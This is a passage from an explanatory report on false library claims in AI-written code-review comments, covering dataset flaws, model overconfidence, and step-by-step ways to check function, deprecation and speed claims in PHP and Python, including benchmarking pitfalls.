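Models also make mistakes about libraries when they write code, but programmers usually discover those quickly. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that invented functions are a minor problem because the program fails as soon as somebody runs it, which he calls "a powerful form of fact checking for free". Some coding agents run their own code and correct the error without help. Willison worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing. He also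 contrasts invented functions with false statements in ordinary prose, which a reader can catch only by checking the facts.

A review comment is prose, so running the code doesn't test every claim in it. Suppose a model tells a PHP programmer to replace sizeof() with array_size(). PHP has no function with that name, so the first run ends in an error and the programmer knows that the advice was bad. If the model instead says to use count() because sizeof() is slower, the program runs and gives the same results as before. The passing tests confirm that count() works, but they don't check whether sizeof() is slower.

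The comment on FreeCAD's loop is similar. If the programmer adds `const` and the loop doesn't modify the entries, the program still works, and nothing on the screen shows that it copies as much data as before.

False advice is most likely to go uncorrected when following it is harmless, because the code still runs. The programmer accepts the change and marks the comment as resolved, and anyone who counts resolved comments as successes will count this one too. Asking the model whether it is sure is less reliable than seeing a run fail, since models sometimes back down even when they were right.

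The false comment may also end up in training data. Public pull request discussions remain online, and researchers build training datasets from them. A later dataset could pair the change from sizeof() to count() with the claim about speed, as an example of good reviewing, though no study has shown this happening.

### Training pairs and scores that ignore truth

Centellas-Claros and colleagues checked the quality of a widely used dataset whose training portion has 117,739 pairs of code changes and review comments. They drew 383 pairs at random, and two researchers independently judged whether each comment was useful feedback that a model could be expected to write after seeing only the diff. The two agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.76) and discussed their disagreements.

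They found 184 of the 383 pairs (48%) unsuitable for training. This does not mean that 48% of the comments were false or that 48% were impossible to check.

| Problem with the pair | Pairs | Share of the 383 |
|---|---|---|
| The comment asks for no change, for example because it is a question or a remark | 98 | 25.6% |
| The comment depends on information that the diff does not contain | 61 | 15.9% |
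| The comment is too unclear or uncertain to act on | 25 | 6.5% |

The 61 pairs that depend on missing information matter most here. A human reviewer may have written an accurate comment after reading another file or an earlier discussion, but the dataset includes the comment without what the reviewer had read. According to Centellas-Claros and colleagues, a model trained on such a pair learns to guess a review instead of working it out from the input.

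A sample of this size puts the share of such pairs in the whole dataset at roughly 12% to 20%. The study doesn't measure how many false comments these pairs lead to. It also concerns data for specialised review models, while many AI reviewers run on general-purpose models trained on far more than pull requests.

The bad pairs are hard to remove automatically. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini to separate suitable pairs from unsuitable ones. On the 383 pairs, the best F1 score for finding suitable pairs was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for random labels. Showing the models the diff as well as the comment usually made the results worse. Both models are old, and a current one might do better.

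The usual way of scoring review models doesn't correct the problem either. Researchers often measure how closely a model's comment resembles the one a human reviewer wrote for the same change. Centellas-Claros and colleagues object that this rewards similar wording when it should reward useful feedback. It also fails to reward truth, as a small constructed example shows. Suppose the human reviewer wrote:

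> sizeof() is an alias of count(); use count().

Now score two model comments by the share of their words that also appear in the human comment.

| Model comment | Words shared | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "sizeof() is slower than count(); use count()." | 5 of 7 | No |
| "Both names call the same function, so this is only a matter of style." | 2 of 14 | Yes |

The false comment scores much higher. Real similarity metrics are more sophisticated, but they still only compare one text with another and don't check either against how PHP behaves. If the human reviewer had written the myth about sizeof() in their comment, a model that repeated it word for word would get a perfect score.

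Some researchers instead use a language model as the judge, which allows for differences in wording. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that such judges favour longer answers and often accept fluent statements that are false.

### What confident wording tells the reader

People naturally treat a precise, unhedged statement as a sign that the speaker has looked something up, but a language model can state a guess in the same way. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A version number or speed ratio in a review comment may also be a guess.

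The best recent measurements come from the 2026 experiment with four leading models. One part of it tested whether the models could judge their own chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues told them how much credit they would get for declining a question. If declining earns 75% credit, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The models judged their own answers too generously. At the 75% level, all four would have scored higher by declining every question, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers each one gave were right. At the 90% level, fewer than 90% of each model's answers were right.

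But the models' confidence did carry some information, because they declined to answer more often as the required confidence level rose. SimpleQA's questions also cover obscure facts, such as the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president, so models may judge their own accuracy better on common library functions. The experiment included no code review.

Post-training may be partly responsible for the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that compares the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, but less well afterwards. However, the chart covers the model's internal probabilities, which someone reading a review comment can't see.

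Gao and colleagues warn that a confident answer is not always correct, and that overconfidence makes hallucinations harder to notice. So readers have little reason to believe a review comment just because it leaves out "probably". Precise details in a comment are useful mainly because they are easy to look up.

Consistency seems to be a better guide to a claim's accuracy than wording. When the models in the 2026 experiment were told that declining would earn half credit, they could already decline if unsure. Having them also decline when two separate answers disagreed still improved all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A claim that changes when the model reviews the same code again is therefore more suspect. But a consistent claim may still be false, because a model that learned from its training text that sizeof() is slow will probably repeat that in both reviews.

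## Checking what a library function is and does

The documentation or the library's code usually settles a claim about a library function. Checking the claim takes up to five steps: finding the installed version, reading the documentation for that version, inspecting the running program, reading the source, and making a short call to the function. The version comes first because every later answer depends on it. After that, a reader can stop once a step settles the claim.

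### Find the installed version

Most languages and libraries can print their own version number. These commands do it for PHP and for PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning:

```
php --version
python -c 'import torch; print(torch.__version__)'
```

OpenDILab, a project that builds software on PyTorch, includes the second command in its documentation, with a warning that the arguments of torch.cat depend on the installed version.

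A library's version number is mostly useful for finding the right documentation and source code. The number alone is enough to reject a comment that recommends a function added in a later release, but not to check most other claims.

The version number reported at the command line can also be the wrong one, because a computer may hold several copies of PHP and the website may run a different copy. A programmer's laptop may also be a release ahead of the server. For libraries, the project's lock file, which records the exact version of each one, is usually a better guide than what is installed on the laptop. If the project is a library that other people install, it has to work on every version it supports, so a claim needs checking against the oldest and newest of them.

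### Read the documentation for that version

Suppose a comment claims that PHP's count() returns 0 when its argument is null. According to PHP.Watch's *count*, that was true before PHP 8.0, and the function returned 1 for anything else it couldn't count. The PHP manual's changelog lists a warning for such values from version 7.2, which an error replaced in version 8.0.

| PHP version | count(null) | count("abc") |
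|---|---|---|
| Before 7.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7.2 to 7.4 | 0, with a warning | 1, with a warning |
| 8.0 and later | TypeError | TypeError |

Calling count(null) throws a TypeError on PHP 8.4 but not on 7.4, so the claim is true for a project on 7.4 and false for one on 8.4.

Documentation is the best source for checking what a function accepts, what it returns and what its developers promise not to change. It is poor for checking claims about speed, because reference pages seldom mention it. For example, the PHP manual's list of aliases includes sizeof() but doesn't mention its speed.

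Documentation is misleading mainly when it describes a different version from the one in use. The PHP manual covers all versions on one page, so the changelog matters as much as the description above it. Many other projects publish separate pages for each release, and a search engine may lead to any of them. Pages also go out of date. The PHP manual's list of aliases still includes is_real(), which PHP 8.0 removed, and many mysql_ functions, which PHP 7 removed, so the list doesn't prove that a function exists in a current version.

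### Inspect the running program

Many languages let a program report facts about its own functions, which programmers call introspection. The answers describe the installed copy, so they can't be for the wrong version unless the reader has started the wrong copy. In Python:

```python
import inspect, json
import numpy as np

help(json.dumps)               # prints the documentation in this copy
inspect.signature(json.dumps)  # lists the arguments
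np.abs is np.absolute          # True
np.abs.__name__                # 'absolute'
```

The third command uses Python's `is` operator, which checks whether two names refer to the same object. In NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, `abs` and `absolute` refer to the same object, so any claim that one behaves differently or runs faster than the other is false.

If the test gives False, the two functions may still do exactly the same work. The test can even give False when it compares a method with itself, because Python builds a new object each time a program fetches a method from a value. For example, if `x` is a string, `x.upper is x.upper` gives False.

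A signature shows whether an argument exists, but not which values it accepts. Checking the signature would not have caught the misspelled rule "genz-malek" that GPT-4o mini passed to SciPy's `cubature()`. Some functions accept any named argument and process the names later, so their signatures show only `**kwargs`. For some functions written in C, Python has no signature available, and `inspect.signature()` raises an error even though the function exists.

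In Ruby, `original_name` returns the name that an alias came from. For example, `[].method(:append).original_name` returns `:push` because Ruby's developers defined `append` as an alias of `push`. But they can also attach the same underlying code to two names separately, and then `original_name` returns each method's own name. As in Python, a match proves that two names share the same code, but a mismatch doesn't prove that their code differs.

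PHP's built-in tools provide less information. The command `php --rf sizeof` prints the function's declaration, and the ReflectionFunction class can report whether a function is deprecated, but neither shows that sizeof() is an alias. A reader has to check the manual or the source to find that out.

### Read the source

The source code is the strongest evidence against a claim like "sizeof() is slower than count()" because it can show whether both names lead to the same work. The manual has already established that the two are aliases, but not whether PHP adds any work for sizeof().

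For an ordinary call to count() or sizeof(), the PHP 8.4 compiler produces the same ZEND_COUNT instruction and records which name the programmer typed. PHP needs that record only to put the right function name in an error message. The code at Debian Sources also shows that the compiler compares the name with a series of names that get special treatment. It does this once, while translating the program, so a loop that calls sizeof() a million times doesn't repeat the comparison.

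Some calls don't use the ZEND_COUNT instruction. If the programmer supplies the optional second argument, which makes count() include the contents of nested arrays, PHP makes an ordinary function call. It does the same in a file with a namespace (a section of a program with its own set of names), unless the programmer writes `\count()` or imports the function. Otherwise, PHP has to check at run time whether the namespace has its own count(). These calls involve extra instructions, which are the same under either name.

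The comment's claim that `sizeof()` is slower than `count()` is false whichever way PHP 8.4 handles the call. A reviewer could truthfully say that `\count()` compiles to less work than `count()` inside a namespace.

Reading the source code can also mislead a reviewer. The easiest copy to find online is often the development version, which may differ from the release the project uses. A reviewer can also read the right file and miss something relevant in another. For example, the file that declares PHP's standard functions marks both key_exists() and sizeof() as aliases, but the compiler treats them very differently, as explained below. Source code also shows only how much work a function does, not how long it takes to run.

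### Make a short call

A single call can settle what a function does with a particular input:

```
php -r 'var_dump(count(null));'
python -c 'print(bool("integer".find("cha")))'
```

On PHP 8.4, the first stops with a TypeError. The second prints True. If the AACR-Bench engineers had run that line, they would have seen that Claude's comment on RAGFlow was right about find().

A short call to the function can show what it does even if nobody has documented the behaviour. But it tests only one input on one version, so it can disprove a claim that the function "always" or "never" does something, but can't prove one. It also misses anything the settings hide. For example, many servers suppress deprecation notices, so a call to a deprecated function runs there without a warning.

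### What "alias" can mean

Showing that two names are aliases refuted the comment on sizeof(), but this doesn't work for every pair of names, because programmers use "alias" for at least three arrangements.

In the strictest one, nothing distinguishes the names once the program is running. NumPy's abs and absolute are the same object. PHP 8.4 produces the same type-checking instruction for is_int(), is_integer() and is_long(), and doesn't record which name the programmer typed. The names can't differ in behaviour or speed, so any comment that claims they do is false. This too depends on the version, since PHP 8.6 deprecates is_integer().

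Two names can also have separate entry points that reach the same implementation. PHP's count() and sizeof() come close to this, since PHP keeps track of the name but does the same work. PyTorch's cat and concat, which join several arrays into one, seem to be a clearer case. PyTorch's C++ reference gives them separate entries, *Function at::cat* and *Function at::concat*. According to GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *How to Concatenate Tensors in PyTorch*, the official documentation calls concat an alias of cat with the same behaviour. The C++ entries show only declarations, so confirming that concat calls cat would require reading the body of concat. If it does, the results will be the same, and concat can be slower only by the time one extra call takes.

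PyTorch has a third name for the operation, concatenate, which is modeled on a NumPy function. When the developers introduced it in *add torch.concatenate, alias of torch.cat*, they decided to leave out two arguments that the NumPy function accepts, dtype and casting. The title calls concatenate an alias of another PyTorch function, which doesn't guarantee that code written for NumPy will work with it. A model that assumed the two libraries' functions take the same arguments would make a false library claim about a function that exists.

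Calling a function an alias is least informative when the library defines that function separately. NumPy documents `amax` as an alias of `max`, yet `np.amax is np.max` gives `False` in NumPy 2 because the library defines each function in full. Both pass their arguments to the same internal routine, so there is no reason to expect different results or a meaningful difference in speed. But a later version could change one definition and not the other.

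PHP's key_exists() checks whether an array contains a given key. The manual lists it as an alias of array_key_exists(), and the two give the same results, but PHP 8.4 compiles them differently. The compiler's list of function names that get special treatment includes array_key_exists but not key_exists. It therefore gives array_key_exists() its own instruction, while key_exists() becomes an ordinary call, with one instruction to set it up, one for each argument and one to carry it out.

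So consider this comment:

> key_exists() is slower than array_key_exists(); use array_key_exists().

It looks like the false comment about sizeof(), but on PHP 8.4 it is probably true. The source gives good reason to expect a difference, though only a measurement can show whether it is large enough to matter. Inside a namespace, without the backslash, both names compile to ordinary function calls, so that reason no longer applies. An alias is no faster than the main name, as Exakat's rule against aliases states, but that doesn't rule out the alias being slower.

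| Pair | What the names share | Can behaviour differ? | Can speed differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy's abs and absolute | One object | No | No |
| PHP 8.4's is_int() and is_integer() | The same instruction | No | No |
| PHP 8.4's count() and sizeof() | The same instruction, plus a record of the name | Only in the wording of errors | No |
| PyTorch's cat and concat | Apparently one implementation with two entry points | Not according to the documentation | By one extra call at most, if concat only calls cat |
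| NumPy 2's max and amax | An internal routine | Not now, but a later version could change one | Not noticeably |
| PHP 8.4's array_key_exists() and key_exists() | The same results from different instructions | No | Yes |

### A deprecation claim from comment to verdict

Here is a constructed comment on a project that runs PHP 8.4.16:

> join() is deprecated; use implode().

join() and implode() both combine the elements of an array into one string. The version is already known, so the next step is to check the documentation. The manual's list of aliases includes join() as an alias of implode(), and a model could easily have turned the list's general warning about old names into "deprecated". But the list isn't a record of deprecations, as the case of is_integer() shows, so it doesn't settle whether join() is deprecated.

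Introspection gives a direct answer:

```
php -r 'var_dump((new ReflectionFunction("join"))->isDeprecated());'
```

On PHP 8.4 this prints `bool(false)`. Running the same line with a deprecated function, such as `assert_options`, tests whether the check can also print `bool(true)`.

PHP's source code also shows that join() is an alias of implode() and isn't deprecated. In the declarations at Debian Sources, a deprecated function has a marker on the line above it. The marker for strptime() gives 8.2 as the version that deprecated it and lists two replacements, and the marker for assert_options() gives 8.3. The only note above join() is "@alias implode".

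A short call completes the check, with all notices switched on so that the settings can't hide one:

```
php -d error_reporting=-1 -d display_errors=1 -r 'echo join(",", [1, 2]);'
```

It prints only `1,2`. The claim is false for PHP 8.4.16. Introspection alone would have been enough, and the other steps are for readers who can't run the project's version of PHP or who need to convince a colleague. The result may not hold for later releases, so anyone who upgrades should run the check again.

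The advice might still be worth taking. The declarations mark implode(), but not join(), as eligible for a faster kind of call that skips some of the usual preparation. A claim that join() was slower, rather than deprecated, would have had some support in the source.

### Checking names against the library automatically

Researchers have automated parts of this lookup. They tested their systems on code that models wrote or code that misuses a library, not on review comments, so their results don't measure how often the systems catch false comments.

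The simplest design automates introspection. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python checker that uses no language model. The checker first parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured outline that shows which libraries the code imports and which functions it calls. It then imports each library, lists the functions the library contains, and stores the list with the library's version number. Finally, it checks whether each function the code calls is on the list.

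If the code calls pd.read_exel(), for example, the checker finds no such function in pandas, a library for tables of data, and suggests the existing name with the closest spelling. It also flags missing imports and a few mismatches, such as opening a ".csv" file with a function for Excel files.

Khati and colleagues tested the checker on 200 short programs that they had GPT-5 write, using five libraries. Of the programs, 161 contained an error of a kind that the checker targets, and 39 were correct.

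| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs (161) | 141 | 20 |
| Correct programs (39) | 0 | 39 |

The checker had 100% precision and 87.6% recall. It also repaired 124 of the faulty programs (77.0%). It analysed all 200 programs in under 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough to run it on every comment.

The perfect precision is uncertain because the test included only 39 correct programs. A checker that wrongly flags about 7% of correct code would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. The researchers also selected the faulty programs to fit the checker's three categories, so recall on errors in real projects could be much lower. Even in this test, the checker missed some wrong names that a complete list should have caught, such as plt.plotx for plt.plot in the plotting library Matplotlib. It found only 72% of the Matplotlib errors.

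This method would work on review comments that claim a function exists. If a model recommends array_size() to a PHP programmer, an equivalent checker for PHP could reject the advice before anybody reads it. Khati and colleagues expect the method to work in any language that has syntax trees and introspection. But a lookup by name can't catch a false deprecation claim, because deprecated and current functions are both in the library. It also can't check a claim like "sizeof() is slower", because both functions being compared exist. The system would also have to find the function names in English prose, which is harder than finding them in code.

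### Fetching the documentation automatically

In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) automated more of the procedure. They worked with Python frameworks for building AI applications, such as LangChain, which change so quickly that models' knowledge of them goes out of date. In one example, GPT-5.2 wrote a LangChain program with three import statements that no longer matched the library because LangChain's developers had moved the components.

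One system first has a model list the libraries that a task needs. A search tool then fetches the official documentation and extracts import statements and short examples from it. A model writes the program from this material, and the system compiles it and installs any missing packages. Another model compares the program with the documentation and sends back corrections until it finds no more problems or reaches the limit on rounds.

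On 300 tasks, the system reduced library errors for all five models tested. GPT-5's errors fell 38.1%, from 168 to 104, and Mistral's fell 54.6%, from 302 to 137. GPT-5's imports of invented libraries fell from 28 to 11.

The researchers also removed one part at a time while using DeepSeek-V3, which shows where the improvement comes from.

| Set-up with DeepSeek-V3 | Library errors in 300 programs |
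|---|---|
| Model alone | 196 |
| Full system without documentation | 177 |
| Full system without the step that lists needed libraries | 164 |
| Full system without the model that checks the result | 149 |
| Full system without compilation | 132 |
| Full system | 114 |

The full system prevented 82 errors, and removing the documentation brought back 63 of them. Ashik and colleagues' study of changing libraries also found that documentation helped models considerably. A reviewer given the right documentation page would probably make fewer false library claims too.

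Majdoub and colleagues chose frameworks that change unusually fast, so a model will probably gain less from reading about a stable function such as count(). Even with the system, GPT-5 still made 104 errors. The paper also reports higher "correctness", from 81% to 85% for GPT-5, but the error counts are more informative because the correctness formula counts programs that compile, and Python will compile a program that imports a library that doesn't exist.

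The system installs a missing package once it has confirmed that PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, has one with that name. This step needs care if anyone adapts the design for review, because anyone can publish a package on PyPI, including under a name that models tend to invent. The existence of a package therefore doesn't show that it is the right one or that it is safe.

### When the model chooses what to look up

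*Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) is the study closest to code review. Its system, DSChecker, prompts a model to judge whether a piece of Python code uses a library correctly. The researchers tested it on 76 pieces of code, made up of 38 real mistakes and a corrected version of each.

In one example, the code uses scikit-learn's SimpleImputer to fill gaps in a table with the average of each column. According to the documentation, SimpleImputer drops any column that has no values, unless the programmer chooses to fill gaps with a constant. The program crashes when it later tries to use a dropped column. To find the mistake, a model needs both the warning in the documentation and the information that one column is empty.

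The researchers compared a prompt containing only the code with one that added any relevant sentence from the documentation and a description of the data. In a more realistic test, the model received only the code but could request any function's documentation or information about any variable. A warning counted as a detection only if the model's explanation was also right. The table gives F1 scores.

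| What the model had | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 50.00% | 52.38% |
| Code, the relevant sentence and a description of the data | 55.70% | 61.18% |
| Code, and the ability to request documentation and data | 48.65% | 43.33% |

Both models did better when they were given the right information, but when they had to find it themselves, they scored lower than with no information. The sample is small and GPT-4o's drop of 1.35 points may be chance, but there is no sign that access to documentation helped when the models had to find the right information themselves.

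The models' documentation requests suggest why. Only 26 of GPT-4o's 111 requests and 15 of Llama's 111 were for the function in question. Some were for functions that did not appear in the code or did not exist, so the models' false beliefs about the library affected even their attempts to check it. When the models got the right page, they often failed to use it. The system returned a function's full documentation, in which the one relevant sentence was easy to miss.

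Models made mistakes even when they had the right sentence. GPT-4o mini, the smallest model tested, scored worse with the extra information, falling from 49.41% to 38.71%. In the SimpleImputer example, it falsely claimed that the tool doesn't accept a whole table. Llama had the best score, but its precision was only 56.52%, so more than four in ten of its warnings were wrong or gave the wrong reason.

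All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at using tools and long documents. Checking a comment is also easier than searching code for mistakes, because the comment names the function. A system that checks "join() is deprecated" can fetch the entry for join() without relying on a model to choose it. That entry may not be enough, because in some of Galappaththi and colleagues' cases the crucial sentence appeared only in a tutorial or an example elsewhere in the documentation.

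## Checking a claim about speed

Timing two pieces of code is harder to get right than looking up a function, and it is often unnecessary. If two function names run the same code, as sizeof() and count() do in PHP 8.4, neither can be slower, so there is nothing to time. If the code differs, it is still worth working out before any timing what kind of slowdown the comment describes and how much of the program's run time it could affect.

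### Growth and fixed costs

Some speed claims are about how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from a set of Python exercises. One solution counts how often each item appears in a list by calling `list.count()` for every item. Each call reads the whole list, so a list of n items takes about n × n steps. Python's `Counter` goes through the list once, in about n steps. The difference is too small to notice with 10 items (100 steps against 10), but large with 100,000 items (10 billion steps against 100,000).

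A reader can check a claim like this by finding the loops and counting the steps. Whether the speed matters depends on how long the list gets in this project.

Other claims are about a fixed amount of extra time, such as the time taken by one more function call or by using dict() instead of {}. Calling sizeof() on every pass of a loop also adds a fixed amount of time per pass, because PHP stores the length of an array and doesn't count the elements again. A reviewer can tell from the code that there is extra time, but can only find out how much by measuring it.

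### What the program could gain

Suppose the code in question takes a share p of the program's run time, and a change makes that code s times as fast. The rest of the program takes as long as before, so the whole program becomes faster by this factor, known as Amdahl's law:

```
1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

If a loop takes 0.4% of the run time and a change makes it twice as fast, the whole program runs 1 / (0.996 + 0.002), or about 1.002, times as fast, a gain of about 0.2%. Deleting the loop would gain only 0.4%.

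| Share of run time | Gain if that code becomes twice as fast | Gain if that code takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 100% |

A profiler, a tool that records how much time a program spends in each function, gives an estimate of p. For a Python program, this command lists the most time-consuming functions first:

```
python -m cProfile -s tottime program.py
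```

Profilers slow down the program they measure, and they usually slow small functions the most, so they tend to overestimate p for a tiny function. If p is still negligible, the comment isn't worth acting on for speed, whether or not its claim is true.

### Setting up a comparison

For Python, the usual timing tool is timeit, which comes with the language. These commands, from the documentation for Python's *timeit*, compare two ways of finding out whether a text contains a letter:

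```
python -m timeit -s "text = 'sample string'; char = 'g'" "char in text"
python -m timeit -s "text = 'sample string'; char = 'g'" "text.find(char)"
```

The part after `-s` prepares the data and doesn't count toward the time. `timeit` then repeats the statement until the total reaches at least 0.2 seconds, does this five times, and reports the best time per execution. The documentation gives 0.0877 microseconds for `in` and 0.342 for `find()`, so the claim that `find()` is slower would be true here, by a factor of nearly four.

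That ratio applies to a text of 13 characters. Both versions search the text, and much of the gap is probably the time taken to call a method, so the ratio should shrink as the text gets longer. It is therefore worth timing several lengths, including the length the project handles.

The content of the input can matter even more than its size. Another example in the documentation compares two ways of handling an attribute (a named part of an object) that may be missing. A program can use `try` and recover if the attribute isn't there, or it can check for it with `hasattr()` first.

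| | `try` | hasattr() |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute missing | 15.7 microseconds | 4.26 microseconds |
| Attribute present | 1.43 microseconds | 2.23 microseconds |

From these figures, `try` is faster overall if the attribute is missing less than about 7% of the time, so the claim that `try` is slower than `hasattr()` is true for some programs and false for others. A second set of timings on the same page puts the break-even point at about 12%, so the direction of each difference is more reliable than its exact size.

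PHP has no timeit, but a short script can do the same job:

```php
<?php
function time_count($items, $calls) {
    $sum = 0;
    $start = hrtime(true);
    for ($i = 0; $i < $calls; $i++) $sum += count($items);
    return [hrtime(true) - $start, $sum];
}
function time_sizeof($items, $calls) {
    $sum = 0;
    $start = hrtime(true);
    for ($i = 0; $i < $calls; $i++) $sum += sizeof($items);
    return [hrtime(true) - $start, $sum];
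}
$items = range(1, 1000);
time_count($items, 1000000);     // warm-up, ignored
time_sizeof($items, 1000000);
for ($pair = 0; $pair < 30; $pair++) {
    $order = $pair % 2 ? ['time_sizeof', 'time_count']
                       : ['time_count', 'time_sizeof'];
    foreach ($order as $f) {
        [$ns, $sum] = $f($items, 1000000);
        echo "$f $ns $sum\n";
    }
}
```

Each function makes a million calls and returns the time in nanoseconds. The script discards the first run of each function, because a first run often includes one-off work. It then records 30 runs of each, alternating which function goes first.

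The switching protects against gradual changes in the machine. Suppose a laptop heats up and each run takes 0.1% longer than the one before. Thirty runs of count() followed by thirty of sizeof() would make sizeof() look about 3% slower. Alternating the order cancels out this effect.

Before comparing two versions, it helps to time one of them against itself. In this script, changing `sizeof` to `count` makes both functions contain the same code. Any difference between their times is then noise, and a real difference between the versions has to be clearly larger.

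pyperf is a more thorough timing tool for Python, and *Run a benchmark* in its documentation shows two measurements of the same expression, which builds a list of 2,000 numbers. The averages were 4.19 and 4.34 microseconds, a difference of 3.6% even though the code was identical. In the slower measurement, one value was 39% above the average, and pyperf printed a warning that the result might be unstable.

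### The minimum or the average

timeit and pyperf summarise their timings differently. According to Python's documentation, slow results usually come from other programs interfering, so the minimum is probably the only number of interest. pyperf reports the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary.

*Unreliable (?) results from timeit (cache issue?)* (Stinner, 2021), by the programmer who wrote pyperf, lists other differences between timeit and pyperf. timeit takes five values from one running copy of Python, whereas pyperf takes 60 values from 20 copies and ignores the first value from each. The separate copies matter because Python places data in memory partly at random each time it starts. If timeit's one copy gets a slow arrangement, all five values may be affected, and taking the minimum doesn't help.

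For checking a review comment, `timeit` is good enough when the difference is large, as it is between `in` and `find()`. For a difference of a few percent, `pyperf` is the safer choice. If one version has the lower minimum time and the other has the lower average, the timings don't support a claim that either is faster.

### Where false differences come from

Many compilers delete work whose result the program never uses. If a test calls a function a million times and ignores the answers, the compiler may remove the calls, and the loop finishes almost at once. That function then looks much faster than a version whose calls the compiler can't remove. The PHP script avoids this by adding up the answers and printing the total.

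*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), a project that times code written by language models, combines the results into a checksum for the same reason. Its C++ tests also prevent the compiler from computing an answer once and reusing it for every call. Doubling the number of calls is a quick way to spot deleted work. If the time doesn't roughly double, the loop isn't doing what it appears to do.

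Programs can also skip work by caching earlier answers. Rua and colleagues found 31 solutions that kept answers from one call to the next. On one exercise, a Java solution seemed to take 31 nanoseconds per call, compared with 2,500 nanoseconds in C++. When the researchers reran 30 of the 31 solutions with a new object for every call, which removes most of the stored answers, the typical solution became 30 times slower. The cached time is realistic only if the real program also needs the same answer repeatedly.

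In languages such as Java and C#, early calls are often slower than later ones because the runtime translates heavily used code into faster instructions while the program runs. PerfArena's harness for short exercises therefore spends 30% of each test on warm-up calls that it doesn't count. Making the test three times as long changed the typical time per call by only 0.8% overall, but by 3.1% in C#. Longer warm-up may not solve the problem, though, as pyperf's documentation cites research in which some programs never settled at a stable speed.

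Other programs running on the same machine add noise to timings. Rua and colleagues sent each solution five times to LeetCode, a website that runs and times programming exercises. For a typical solution, the slowest run took 26% longer than the fastest, and in the worst case it took 8.5 times as long. Someone who times two identical programs once each on a shared server could easily see a difference this large. The researchers repeated all their measurements on their own machine.

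Programs running on separate processors can still interfere with each other through a shared cache, according to a guide from Google's Benchmark project, distributed by Debian. Processors also change speed with heat and workload, and a laptop may slow down on battery power. pyperf's *Tune the system for benchmarks* describes a command that reduces some of these effects. It also suggests running a benchmark once on an idle machine and once while a script keeps the machine busy. If the two results aren't close, background load is affecting the timings.

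### How one run can confirm a false claim

Suppose a programmer uses the PHP script to check the claim that sizeof() is slower than count() and gets these hypothetical timings for the first six pairs.

| Pair | count(), assumed | sizeof(), assumed | sizeof() compared with count() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 ms | 8.5 ms | 4.9% slower |
| 2 | 8.4 ms | 8.2 ms | 2.4% faster |
| 3 | 8.0 ms | 8.1 ms | 1.3% slower |
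| 4 | 8.3 ms | 8.0 ms | 3.6% faster |
| 5 | 8.1 ms | 8.3 ms | 2.5% slower |
| 6 | 8.5 ms | 8.2 ms | 3.5% faster |

Over all six pairs, the averages are 8.23 and 8.22 milliseconds, and the best time is 8.0 for both. A programmer who stopped after the first pair would conclude that the comment was right and that sizeof() makes the code about 5% slower.

Such a first result would not be unusual. If single timings have a standard deviation of 3%, the difference between two timings has a standard deviation of about 4.2% (3% times the square root of 2). If the noise is bell-shaped, one pair of timings has a 32% chance of showing sizeof() as more than 2% slower, even though the two versions are identical. Someone who expects that result and tries up to three times has a 68% chance of getting it.

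Published research seems to contain a mistake of this kind. Mercury, a test of whether models write fast Python, runs each solution only once. For one task, its "more efficient" solution only reorders the conditions in the other version. Le and colleagues ran both versions 30 times, found no significant difference, and attributed the original result to noise.

### How many runs are enough

A rough formula gives the number of runs that each version needs:

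```
runs of each version ≈ 16 × (noise / difference)²
```

Here "noise" is the standard deviation of single runs and "difference" is the smallest difference worth detecting, both as percentages. With that many runs, a real difference of this size has an 80% chance of being detected, and two identical versions have a 5% chance of appearing to differ. The 16 is rounded from 15.7, which the table uses.

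| Difference to detect | Runs of each version with 3% noise | Runs of each version with 1.3% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 7 |
| 1% | 141 | 27 |
| 0.5% | 565 | 106 |
| 0.05% | 56,500 | 10,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Halving the noise cuts the number of runs to a quarter, so a quiet machine can save a lot of time. The 1.3% column uses the typical noise that Rua and colleagues measured on their machine for the LeetCode exercises. They ran each solution seven times, which gave a margin of error of 1.2% for each average, and they treated two solutions as tied if their averages were within 1.7%.

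At the other extreme, a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference on open-source software, described a test of a Java web application in which the noise was 11.8%. The test warmed up for 20 seconds and measured for 15, and it reported many differences that weren't real. The speaker's first advice was to run tests for longer. With that much noise, detecting a 5% difference would take about 87 runs of each version.

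A case like the last row of the table could plausibly come up in a review. Suppose that a comment objects to an extra function call that adds 1 microsecond, or 0.05%, to an operation that takes 2 milliseconds. Detecting this difference by timing the whole operation would take about 56,500 runs of each version, and a small bias, such as one from an unlucky arrangement in memory, could still be larger than the effect. It is much easier to time the call by itself in a microbenchmark, where 1 microsecond stands out, and then divide by 2 milliseconds.

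Timing also can't prove that two versions are equally fast. After 141 runs of each version with 3% noise, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.7%, so timing can show at most that the versions are within about 0.7% of each other. Only the source code can show that count() and sizeof() do the same work.

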